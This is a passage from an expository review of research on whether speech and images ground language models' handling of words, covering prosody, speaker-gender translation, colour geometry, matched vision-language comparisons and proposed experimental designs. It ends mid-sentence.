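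Some researchers are trying to keep the emphasis when the translation is also spoken. *StressTransfer* (2025) describes a system that was trained on synthetic speech but, in a test with real recordings, marked stress in its translations more accurately than commercial language models did. *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) counts a sentence as correct only if every stressed English word is also stressed in the Chinese. GPT-4o's audio version, Qwen2.5-Omni and a cascade using Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to meet this standard. All three use older models, and newer ones may do better. Keeping the emphasis is also a different task from choosing between "professeurs d'allemand" and "professeurs allemands", so a system could put the stress in the right place and still choose the wrong words.

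### Grammatical gender from the speaker's voice

"I was born in Lyon" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but its French translation usually does. A man writes "Je suis né à Lyon" and a woman writes "Je suis née à Lyon". If nothing else in the text helps, a text-only system has to guess, and it usually chooses the masculine. A voice gives some evidence about the person "I" refers to, so this is the closest speech comes to the photograph of the man with his bat.

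Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, tested three systems on such sentences, translating from English into French, Italian and Spanish. Speakers had declared their own pronouns. These are the averages, counting only cases where the system produced one of the two expected forms:

| System | Feminine forms right (%) | Masculine forms right (%) | COMET |
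|---|---|---|---|
| Older direct model | 78.5 | 92.3 | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 50.7 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 14.3 | 90.3 | 80.4 |

The older model produced the worst translations overall but was by far the best at getting gender right. ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which converts speech vectors into a form the translation model can use. In ZeroSwot, a classifier trained to detect the speaker's gender scored about 90 before the adapter and 61 after it. Making speech vectors resemble text vectors seems to remove much of the information that text doesn't contain.

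Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied how the older model chooses the gender of words that refer to the speaker. In one example, a woman says "I have become", which needs "diventato" in Italian if the speaker is a man and "diventata" if the speaker is a woman. The masculine form made up 57 percent of the cases in the training data. Without the audio information, the model gave the masculine form a relative probability of 85 percent, but with the woman's voice it gave the feminine form 99 percent.

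They also masked small parts of the recordings to see which ones changed the model's choice between feminine and masculine forms. The most influential word was often "I", which doesn't mark gender in English but carries the speaker's voice. Pitch mattered less than researchers had assumed. The model relied more on formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels and also differ on average between men's and women's voices. Masking changed feminine choices two to three times as often as masculine ones, which suggests that the model needs positive evidence for a feminine form and otherwise defaults to the masculine.

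A speaker's voice can also lead a system to choose the wrong gender. Some women have voices that a system would classify as male, and some speakers are neither men nor women. Conti and colleagues therefore don't recommend inferring gender from the voice, even though it raises accuracy on this test. An audiobook narrator's "I" usually refers to a character, whose gender may differ from the narrator's. In "My doctor called", the speaker's voice is no evidence of the doctor's gender, so a system that chose the feminine "dottoressa" in Italian because the speaker was a woman would be guessing.

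Text can be a safer source than sound for the speaker's gender if the speaker provides it. The interpreting system in *Language-free Experience at Expo 2025 Osaka* (2026) used written tags, including "female" or "male" for Thai, where the polite particle at the end of a sentence depends on the speaker's gender. A tag has the same advantage as a written description of a picture, and the speaker can correct it.

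The problem also arises only in certain sentences. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) found a first-person pronoun in 97.8 percent of the test utterances whose translation depended on the speaker's gender. Only 19.4 percent of the usable training data contained one, and many of those sentences, such as "I like tea", need no gendered form in French.

### Sounds that aren't speech

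"Look at that crane" could be about a bird or a machine. German uses "Kranich" for the bird and "Kran" for the machine, so a recording with a diesel engine in the background could help a system choose. The engine noise wouldn't help with French, which uses "grue" for both.

Experiments that use background sound to convey the setting are very hard to find, and there may be none. Papi and colleagues added traffic-like ambient noise and the babble of other voices to their recordings, but only to make the speech harder to understand. The closest work conveys the setting by other means. The Expo system had written tags for scenes such as "medical" and "sports", and Fantinuoli's interpreter used a webcam. Some existing models could be tested with background sound. SALMONN, for example, has a second encoder for general audio, but ContraProST tested it only on speech.

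### What the audio results support

The context claim holds for speech, though the gains from prosody are small, even on a test with only sentences where prosody should matter. The speaker's voice made a much larger difference to grammatical gender in the older direct model. Text can convey both kinds of information without sound, since italics can mark the stress in "These are *German* teachers" and a tag can give the speaker's gender.

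These experiments don't test the learning claim, because the systems had the recording, or a transcript of it, when they translated. A proper test would train one model with speech and another without it, then compare them on written sentences. Both models would also need the same text, since the transcripts that come with speech collections could improve a model by themselves.

Prosody supports the reference claim very little. A listener can tell from the stress on "German" which meaning the speaker intends, but the stress doesn't connect the word "teachers" to any teachers. Someone who thinks written words alone can't refer to things has no reason to think that adding stress would help.

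The speaker's voice is a better case. The older model trained on TED talks translated by people who could usually tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman, so the correct French or Italian often depended on the speaker's gender. Training would then favour an internal state that carries information about the speaker, much as it did for the third translator and its bats. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, such a state could be about the speaker's gender, or perhaps only about a type of voice. But the voice gives the model no comparable connection between "Lyon" and the city, and a recording of somebody saying "bat" contains no sound made by a bat.

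## Whether training with images improves a system's grasp of words

The learning claim is that training with images improves how a system handles text even when it no longer has the images. Training on photographs of dogs, for example, might help a system handle written sentences about dogs, but how much it can help depends on how much the system could have learned about dogs from text alone.

### Three colours and the distances between them

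Colour is a good test because people learn it by seeing, and psychologists have measured how much colours differ in appearance. CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives every colour three coordinates, one for lightness, one from green to red, and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. Red and orange are fairly close, orange and green are further apart, and red and green are further apart still.

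A language model has a vector for each of these three words, so it also has three distances. The two sets of distances are in different units, but researchers can compare their order. Suppose the model also puts red closest to orange, but puts red closer to green than orange is, perhaps because people often mention red and green together when they write about traffic lights. Three distances allow three comparisons between one distance and another. The model agrees with human vision on two of them and disagrees on one. Kendall's tau turns this into a score:

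$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{2 - 1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and chance would give a score near 0. Researchers call this kind of comparison representational similarity analysis.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied it to 18 common English colour words, which make 153 pairs. They took each word's place in CIELAB from a survey in which Americans named 330 colour chips. To get the word vectors, they ran hundreds of short sentences like "the skirt is red" through BERT, a text-only model from 2018, and averaged the results.

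In these sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24, meaning that about 62 percent of the comparisons agreed with human vision, compared with 50 percent by chance. The match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. Some neighbourhoods matched closely. For example, in both spaces the words nearest to "violet" included "purple" and "lavender", while "olive" and "gray" were among the furthest away.

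Simpler models can do this too. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counting which words appear within three places of each other scored 0.17. BERT had a clearer lead in a second test, which converted word vectors directly into colour coordinates. It predicted the coordinates of warm colours better than those of cool ones. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched human vision less well, presumably because such phrases give little information about how the colour looks.

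Abdou and colleagues also tested two early models trained with pictures or video, VisualBERT and VideoBERT. They found no major differences from the text-only models, but they call this part of their work preliminary.

### Teaching GPT-3 a few colours

A language model might represent how colours relate to one another without linking any colour word to the colour it stands for. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could supply that link. They gave GPT-3 a list of colour codes with their names, such as (255, 0, 0) for red, covering the primary and secondary colours and various shades of red. They then gave it the code for a colour not on the list, such as navy blue, and asked for its name.

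GPT-3 was right 23 percent of the time by a lenient standard that would accept "red" for "deep tuscan red". The four smaller models tested were right 6 to 11 percent of the time.

GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, since many web pages contain tables of colour codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had the wrong code but the distances between colours stayed the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods, where a person who is told that east is north will conclude that west is south. GPT-3 was right about the rotated colours 21 percent of the time, almost as often as about the real ones. When Patel and Pavlick assigned the names to codes at random, which did not preserve the distances, its score fell to 11 percent.

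So GPT-3 had learned something about how colours relate to one another, and it could use this knowledge when given a few examples to start from. Its accuracy was low, but GPT-3 is now a very old model, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on what models can learn from text.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth are in some ways like a text-only model, because they learn about colour mostly from what other people say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they still know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults also give almost the same answers when researchers ask which visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", are alike in meaning.

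Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, discusses a 2021 experiment in which Judy Kim and others asked blind and sighted people to name a common colour for various objects, and to say how likely two examples of the same object were to share a colour. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did about the objects' colours. The two groups did equally well on the second question, and both thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match, but that two pairs of pants might well not.

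Blind participants also gave sensible explanations for colours they had got wrong. Some said polar bears are black because black absorbs heat in the cold, whereas most sighted people said they are white for camouflage in the snow. Such explanations come from reasoning about causes, not just from remembering which words go together.

What people learn without sight also has limits. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that when participants judged how similar words were, the correlation between blind and sighted people's answers was 0.87 for verbs describing mouth actions, but only 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Most people can't handle a heron or a giraffe, so touch can't make up for sight as it can with a cup. Blind people also share weaker associations only in part. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier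 Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people do.

This evidence shows that people can learn a good deal about colour without seeing it. It doesn't show that text alone would have been enough, because, as Harnad objected, blind people have their other senses to build on. A text-only model has to learn about colour, smell and touch entirely from text.

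### Smells, textures and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of words and senses. They used surveys in which thousands of people had rated English words, covering 18 scales in total. Seven scales don't ask about any particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant a flower is or how easy it is to picture. Six ask about the senses (including sensations inside the body), such as how much people experience a flower by smell. Five ask about parts of the body, such as how much people experience a flower through movements of the torso.

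Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four language models. The models at first replied that they had no bodies, so they changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows on how many scales there was no good evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
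|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both text-only models did worst on the senses and on movement, possibly because people write less about what their arms do when they pick a flower than about how much they like it. Their ratings may also have understated what the models had learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings, without any pictures, considerably improved a model's other ratings.

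Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, to test whether images had helped. If they had, the largest improvements should be on scales related to sight. Ease of picturing is one of these, because people who rate a word highly on it usually also rate it highly for sight. Taste is almost unrelated to sight. How closely each scale was related to sight explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, and about 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's.

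That is suggestive, but these commercial models differ in many ways besides their training images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the study's results also raise doubts. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell far short of the agreement between individual people, while GPT-4 came very close to it. Photographs seem unlikely to have taught GPT-4 that much about taste, so something else about the model must have improved. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, also performed about as well as GPT-4, so it seems that a better text-only model can close much of the gap that Xu and colleagues link to images.

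### Training with images and testing with text

A fairer test gives only text to two models that are as alike as possible, except that one was trained with images. If they perform equally well, there is little reason to think grounding matters for that task, as *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out.

Early results were mixed. In 2021, Yun and colleagues compared VisualBERT and VideoBERT with text-only versions of the same models. The models trained with images were not significantly better on tests that included answering questions about everyday physics, working out what a pronoun refers to, and combining adjectives with nouns. Another 2021 study, by Pezzelle and colleagues, found that such models beat BERT at judging how similar words are, but only for concrete words.

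The amount of text may explain part of this. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024) compared models trained with and without images on different amounts of text. Images helped the models learn words, but almost only when there was little text. This fits the wolfhound example, since a photograph adds little once a system has seen a word thousands of times. Large language models are well past that point. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 trained on.

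### Folded wings and vertical nails

Images might also teach a model to infer details that a sentence implies but doesn't mention. "The ranger saw the eagle in the nest" suggests that the eagle's wings are folded, while "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" suggests that they are spread. People who read one of these sentences are quicker to recognise an eagle in a picture if its wings are in the position the sentence implies. Some psychologists take this as evidence that people understand sentences partly by imagining what they describe.

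Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted this experiment for ImageBind, a model that places text, pictures and sounds in one vector space. They measured whether a sentence's vector was closer to the picture that matched it than to the one that didn't. It was closer for shape, as with the eagle, and for colour, as when Joanne always or never takes milk in her coffee, but both effects were very small. There was no effect for the direction an object pointed, how large it would look from the reader's position, or how loud it would sound.

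A second experiment is more relevant to the learning claim because part of it used only text. Jones and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions such as "The eagle's wings were folded". In ImageBind's vectors, the sentence about the nest was slightly closer to the correct description, but again the effect appeared only for shape. Neither GPT-2, a text-only model of similar size, nor BERT showed an effect for any feature.

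Jones and colleagues think these results are consistent with the idea that training on images made ImageBind more sensitive to such details. However, when they compared ImageBind and GPT-2 directly, the difference was not statistically significant. When both models' effects are small, chance can easily make one significant and the other not. The two models also learned different tasks. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, while ImageBind's text encoder learned to produce a single vector for a whole caption, which may suit this kind of test better.

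In the results for direction, ImageBind could tell a horizontal nail from a vertical one when given a picture and an explicit description, but it did not connect "He hammered the nail into the floor" with a vertical nail. So a model can learn from pictures what "vertical" looks like without getting better at inferring from a sentence that something is vertical. The learning claim requires improvement in that inference, at least for a system that will only ever get text.

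### Pairs of models built from the same parts

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared larger and more recent models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that most people can answer by imagining a situation. One asks whether frying fish or steaming fish is louder. Another asks which way the bottom half of a 3 opens when the numeral is cut in half horizontally. The questions contained no pictures, so text-only models could answer them too.

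The main test compares four pairs of models, each made up of a text-only model and a vision-language model. The vision-language model started from the text-only model, or a close relative of it, and then trained further with images. Each question had four possible answers, so a model would score 25 percent by guessing.

| Text-only model | Score (%) | Vision-language model | Score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
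| Vicuna-7B | 38.25 | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64 | 3.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96 | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36 | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.00 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.32 | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.89 | 1.57 |

Training with images seems to have given a small benefit rather than none. All four pairs improved, by an average of 2.32 points, and the average gain was somewhat larger on the visual questions (2.7 points) than on the others (1.4). Yang and colleagues conclude instead that training with images gave no clear advantage, and the gain is certainly small compared with the gap between the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 69.04 percent, and the human score of 86.00 percent.

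The images may not have caused this lead. Training a vision-language model also involves more text, including captions and written answers to questions. That extra text might have taught the models something about how things look, or just made them better at answering questions. The size of the lead also depends on which version of Qwen2-7B is used for comparison. Against the version trained to follow instructions, which scored 47.82, the vision-language model's lead would be about twice as large.

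Further training on text helped one model far more than pictures had helped any of the others. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on some of their own written questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 58.21 to 79.29 percent. This suggests that much of what a model needs for such questions can come from text. But GPT-4o mini already takes images as input, so the result doesn't show what a model trained only on text could do, and the same training produced no significant improvement in the Qwen2 models.

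Yang and colleagues' second test used only word vectors. For example, a model passed an item if its vector for "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". This is hard for models that learn from context, because people use "small" and "big" in very similar sentences. BERT got 72.21 percent of the items right, the best overall score, while VisualBERT got 64.18 percent. Among the newer pairs, two vision-language models scored slightly lower than their text-only counterparts and two scored slightly higher.

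CLIP, which learned by matching captions to photographs, did unusually well on visual words. It got 75.37 percent right, compared with 70.44 percent for BERT, but did worse than BERT on words for the other senses. A caption that calls a big dog small doesn't match its photograph, so CLIP's training helps it distinguish "big" from "small". Most of the other vision-language models added images to a language model that had already learned its words from text. The benefit of images may therefore depend on when they are introduced and what task the model is trained to do with them.

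All of these models are at least two years old, and current ones would probably score much higher. Higher scores would not show whether images were responsible, because the strongest models now usually train on images and text together and have no text-only version to compare them with.

### Do image models and text models end up alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues offered a possible reason for such small gains. They argued that photographs and text are both products of the same world, so a network that gets good enough at modelling either will begin to reflect that world in its vectors. Image models and language models should therefore become more alike as they improve, even if they were never trained on any of the same data.

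One test of whether language models and image models represent things similarly used pictures with matching captions. For each pair, it compared the captions whose vectors were closest in a language model with the pictures closest in an image model, and counted how many of these neighbours corresponded. If the two models agree and a caption about a beach is close to captions about a harbour and a lighthouse, the picture of the beach should be close to the pictures of the harbour and the lighthouse. Better language models tended to agree more with image models. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar pattern, in which language models and vision models seem to develop more similar geometries as they get larger.

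If the proposal is right, it counts against the claim that training with images improves a system's grasp of words in the long run. A language model that could learn the same geometry from text would gain little from pictures, except perhaps learning it sooner. That would fit the finding that images help mainly when text is scarce.

But the models are still a long way from this. Huh and colleagues' best match between a language model and an image model scored only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. They left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. Xu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a real difference, since their text-only models matched people much less well on the senses and movement than on general scales. Even if models keep becoming more alike, they may never become the same, because there may be things about a beach that nobody writes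 down and others that no photograph shows.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also object to treating a similar geometry as grounding. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, they argue that a match between visual and verbal vectors is only a correlation, whereas Harnad's idea of grounding requires words to be causally connected to what they stand for.

The results with rotated colours also bear on reference. GPT-3 did about as well when red was given another colour's code, provided the distances between the colours stayed the same. Its knowledge of those distances therefore fitted the false colour scheme nearly as well as the true one, so it needed other information to determine which scheme the words referred to. In this experiment, that information came from the examples in the prompt.

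A defender could reply that real colour space is irregular. People can distinguish more shades in some parts of it than in others, so with enough colour words, only one way of lining up the two spaces might fit well. A researcher could then work out which word goes with which colour from the distances alone. But this would show only that the researcher can match them, not that the model's word "red" was already about red. Similarly, a map of an imaginary island doesn't become a map of a real one because someone discovers an island of the same shape. According to the theories of reference discussed earlier, the missing connection would come from causes, communities or training history.

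### How a word and its cue become linked inside a model

Wu and colleagues looked for a more limited causal connection, inside the model. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include both what people said and notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in the notes and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "giraffe", so it had to learn any connection between them.

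To test for a connection, they gave the model a note saying that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". They measured how surprising the model found "book" as the next word:

$$s(w \mid c) = -\log P(w \mid c)$$

Here $P(w \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives the word $w$ after the context $c$. They then changed the note so that the child had asked for a toy, and measured the surprise at "book" again. The difference is what the right cue contributes:

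$$G = s(\text{book} \mid \text{toy in the note}) - s(\text{book} \mid \text{book in the note})$$

This is a small version of the mismatched-image test. Wu and colleagues averaged the result over 100 nouns, with many wrong notes for each. In transformers, $G$ grew steadily during training. At first it was largest for words whose two tokens had often appeared near each other. Later this pattern weakened while $G$ kept growing, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than which tokens go together. An older kind of network, the LSTM, learned which tokens went together but made little use of the note. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a single running summary, whereas a transformer can look up the note directly through attention.

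A transformer has many attention units, called heads. Wu and colleagues found a few, mostly in the middle layers, that carried information from the "book" in the note to the point where the model was about to predict the spoken word. They switched these heads off to test whether the prediction depended on them. In the fully trained model, the average surprise rose from 4.77 to 5.62. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, this means the probability of the right word fell by more than half. When they instead switched off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, the average surprise was 4.76.

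A repeat of the experiment used real pictures and conversations about them. For the wrong cue, software painted over the object. The effect of the cue was smaller but still clear. Switching off the attention heads that drew most heavily on the object's part of the picture raised the surprise from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

The intervention is stronger evidence than a similar geometry because it shows that the model uses this link to choose its words. In the main experiment, though, the "environment" was also text, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part can be seen as a study of how a model connects one symbol with another. The version with pictures shows a simple kind of sensorimotor grounding, since it links a word to part of an image.

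Neither version tests whether training with images improves a model's grasp of words, because the model always had the cue when it made its prediction. The heads might do nothing useful for a sentence that comes without a note or a picture. In translation, they are most likely to be useful for checking whether a system attends to the bat in a picture before it chooses between "batte" and "chauve-souris".

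### From knowing words to translating them

The comparisons of matched models tested similarity judgments and multiple-choice questions, and none measured translation. Knowing that frying is louder than steaming rarely changes how anyone translates "fry". Even if pictures improve a model's sensory knowledge by two or three points, its translations could stay the same.

An older experiment, Elliott and Kádár's *Imagination Improves Multimodal Translation* (2017), did test translation. It trained an English–German system to translate Multi30K's captions and, at the same time, to predict the vector of each caption's photograph from the English words. Both tasks used the same encoder, so anything it learned from the photographs could affect the translations. The finished system needed no pictures, and it translated captions better than a system trained only to translate.

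The learning claim predicts this improvement, but regularisation could also explain it. The second task may have helped in the same way as the random numbers in the tests of Gated Fusion, even if the system learned nothing from the photographs about what the words mean.

The newer comparison by Musacchio and colleagues has a different problem, because the vision-language model that translated better from text alone had also trained on more text. So there is evidence that systems trained with images can translate better even when given only text, but not that the images cause the improvement.

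If images help, they should help most with languages that have only a few thousand translated sentences, where many ordinary words are as rare as "wolfhound" was in the earlier example. But captions in these languages are likely to be scarce too, and without captions a system can't connect the language's words to the photographs.

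## What would count as evidence that grounding has improved

A higher translation score can support the context claim or the learning claim, depending on what the researchers compared. A score alone can't support the reference claim, because two systems can produce the same translations even if only one system's words refer to things. Each claim therefore needs its own test, designed to rule out a different rival explanation.

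| Claim | Test that could support it | Rival explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Context: a picture helps a system choose the right translation | Translate the same sentences with the right picture, other pictures, a description and no picture | Regularisation; a general effect of having any image |
| Learning: training with pictures gives better representations of words | Train matched models with and without pictures, then give them only text | More training text or computation; regularisation |
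| Reference: pictures make words be about things, and text alone cannot | Find the internal state for a thing, change it, check the output, and find out why training kept that state, in models trained with and without pictures | Mere correlation; a state that tracks only how people use words |

### Five conditions for the context claim

To test the context claim, researchers could train one vision-language model twice on the same translated sentences, once with their pictures and once without. They would then test both versions on sentences that need the picture, such as "He is holding a bat", and on sentences that don't, such as "He sat on the bank of the river". Useful information from a picture should help only with the first kind, whereas regularisation should help with both.

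The version trained without pictures would translate every sentence from the text alone. The version trained with pictures would translate each sentence four times: with the right picture, a mismatched one, a blank one, and a written description in place of a picture. Its training should also include some descriptions, or it might handle them badly. The no-image score has to come from the version trained without pictures because regularisation happens during training. If one version produced all five scores, regularisation would raise them all unnoticed.

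A blank image can't replace a test with no image, because adding one can change a model's score. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested models on possessives such as "mine" and "yours". GPT-4o got 70.3 percent right with no image and 63.3 percent with a blank one, while a small InternVL model got zero with no image and 14.1 percent with a blank one.

The numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of sentences translated correctly under three possible outcomes.

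| Outcome | Sentences | No image | Right picture | Mismatched picture | Blank picture | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Picture needed | 45 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Regularisation | Text enough | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Information that words can carry | Picture needed | 45 | 70 | 44 | 45 | 70 |
| Information that words can carry | Text enough | 80 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
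| Information that only the picture carried | Picture needed | 45 | 70 | 44 | 45 | 52 |
| Information that only the picture carried | Text enough | 80 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

In the regularisation outcome, training with pictures helps, but what the test pictures show makes no difference. A researcher who compared only the first two columns would see a four-point gain and wrongly credit the photographs. Actual results may combine this effect with real use of the picture, so the difference in score between the right picture and a blank one is a better measure of what the picture's content adds.

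If the description works as well as the picture, the context claim is true, but the system needed only a fact that someone could write down. If the description works much less well, the picture seems to have supplied something the description lacked. The writer may have left out the relevant detail, so researchers could ask several people who know both languages to write new descriptions after reading the sentence. If the gap remained, the picture probably supplied something people find hard to put into words, though text could still convey it as typed-out pixel values.

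Li and colleagues came close to this design with their Chinese social media posts. They gave four model configurations no picture, the right picture, a random one, or a description that people had checked. These are the average scores, from 0 to 3:

| What the post requires | No picture | Right picture | Random picture | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 1.946 | 2.242 | 1.941 | 2.316 |
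| The picture and knowledge of slang | 1.788 | 2.020 | 1.711 | 2.035 |
| Knowledge of slang | 2.190 | 2.221 | 2.116 | 2.251 |

This looks like information that can be put into words. The description did slightly better than the picture for all three kinds of post, but the model that judged the translations was also given a description of the picture, which may have favoured translations that borrowed a description's wording. The study did not test blank pictures or versions of the models trained without images, so it could not have detected regularisation. That is less of a worry for large models than for small networks trained on 29,000 captions.

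### Matched training for the learning claim

A fair test of the learning claim would give both models the same training text, computation and information, but no single comparison can match all three. If one model trains on captions with photographs and another on the captions alone, the first has more information. Giving the second model descriptions of the photographs makes up for that, but then it has more text.

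A test of grounding needs at least three models, all trained on the same captions in the same order. One also gets the photographs, one gets meaningless padding of the same length, and one gets written descriptions, padded to that length. Researchers then test all three on text alone. If the model trained on photographs beats the one trained on padding, it has probably learned something from the pictures. If it also beats the one trained on descriptions, it has learned something from the pictures that the descriptions did not provide. A fourth model, trained on mismatched photographs, would check whether regularisation explains the gain, because varied pictures disturb training in a way that constant padding doesn't.

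In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared images with padding by training pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, on up to 325 billion tokens. The two models in each pair had the same design, training text, data order and number of tokens, but in one of them a fixed vector replaced every piece of every image.

On ordinary text, the image-trained models' prediction errors differed from their twins' by no more than about 0.13 percent in either direction. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were very similar. The largest pair differed more on spatial problems stated in words. Training with images gave the most lasting advantage in working out where things were, navigating and planning, and a less consistent one in geometry and physical common sense.

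This is better evidence for the learning claim than the earlier comparisons of released models, because additional text can't explain the difference. But no model was trained on written descriptions of the same scenes, which might have taught the same spatial skills, and none was trained on mismatched images. The tests did not include translation or newly taught words. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their fitted trends don't show that repeating the training would give the same result.

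Adding pictures to training can also change the text and batch sizes, and those changes can greatly affect scores. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares text-only and multimodal training on small amounts of data. One of its controls used the text and batch sizes of the multimodal training but no images, and it scored 5.71 points below the original text-only model. Without that control, a researcher might have blamed the pictures for the loss.

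A negative result may also reflect the training method more than the usefulness of pictures. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, images helped when the researchers broke each caption into single words, which removed what a model could learn from words appearing together. With whole captions, most of the benefit disappeared. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) introduced a different method of training with images, and on two tests of word knowledge, the method kept its advantage up to the largest amount of data tried.

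### Teaching the model a new word

Familiar words are a poor test of what a model learns from pictures, because it may already have learned them from text. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a word. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a model sees a picture of an unfamiliar object with a made-up name, along with other captioned pictures, and then must name an altered version of the object. To show that the model has learned the word's meaning from pictures, researchers also need a final test without a picture.

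Translation into Chinese could test whether grounding has improved. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and the choice often depends on shape. Many long, thin things take "tiáo" and many flat things take "zhāng". Suppose "dax" is an invented word for a long, thin object, and a model trains on photographs of daxes with captions that never mention their shape. When it later translates "She bought three daxes" from text alone, it should favour "tiáo", while an otherwise identical model trained on padding instead of photographs would have no information about the shape. If a third model, trained on the sentence "a dax is long and thin" instead, does as well as the first, text can supply the same information as the photographs. The test would need many invented words for objects of both shapes, since a model might favour one measure word for other reasons.

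In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) tried another way of teaching a language model words with pictures. Bylinina gave many words starting vectors computed from pictures of what they name, rather than the usual random numbers, then trained the model on about 10 million words of text. The image networks that produced these vectors had never trained on captions, so the vectors added no information from other text.

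The resulting models scored higher than their text-only counterparts on questions about the properties of objects, such as the colour of a banana. The average gain was 1.30 points, rising to 3.65 points on harder questions involving made-up concepts. All nine versions improved on both sets of questions. But no model had been given pictures of the made-up concepts, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn a new word from pictures and then use it in text.

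It is also unclear whether the words with pictures benefited more than the others. On a second test, pairs in which both nouns had started with picture vectors improved by about three percentage points, compared with about one point for other pairs. But the words with pictures were also more common, and after Bylinina corrected for frequency, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.2 and 1.0 points.

### Errors that affect several tests

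Some test items that seem to need a picture can be solved from text. When Li and colleagues reviewed 159 posts that had passed an earlier check, they found that about a third could be translated without the picture. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a similar problem with exam questions that include images. On the art questions, GLM-5.2 scored 63.3 percent without the images and 56.7 percent with them. On the accounting questions, where the images contained data that the text didn't repeat, adding the images raised its score from 36.7 to 56.7 percent.

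Those percentages fit 30 questions per subject, so the drop in art would be only two questions. Small samples are an even bigger problem when researchers want to compare a picture with a description, because the difference may be small. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual .05 threshold, they need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, q}{\delta^2}$$

sentences, where $q$ is the share of sentences that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong. If $q$ is 20 percent, detecting a difference of five points takes about 630 sentences, far more than Fantinuoli used or CoMMuTE contains. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that a description is as good as a picture. Showing that the two are within three points of each other would take about 1,900 sentences under the same assumption.

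Training adds another source of chance. Bylinina trained one pair of models three times with different random starting points. The advantage on object properties appeared every time, but on every other test that needed no further training, the sign of the difference changed between runs. Someone with a single run could easily have reported that pictures improved or worsened a model's grammar.

Model-based judges can hide real differences. Li and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings of 1,160 translations. It recognised 89 percent of the adequate translations but only 56 percent of the inadequate ones. If it makes these errors at the same rate in every condition, then

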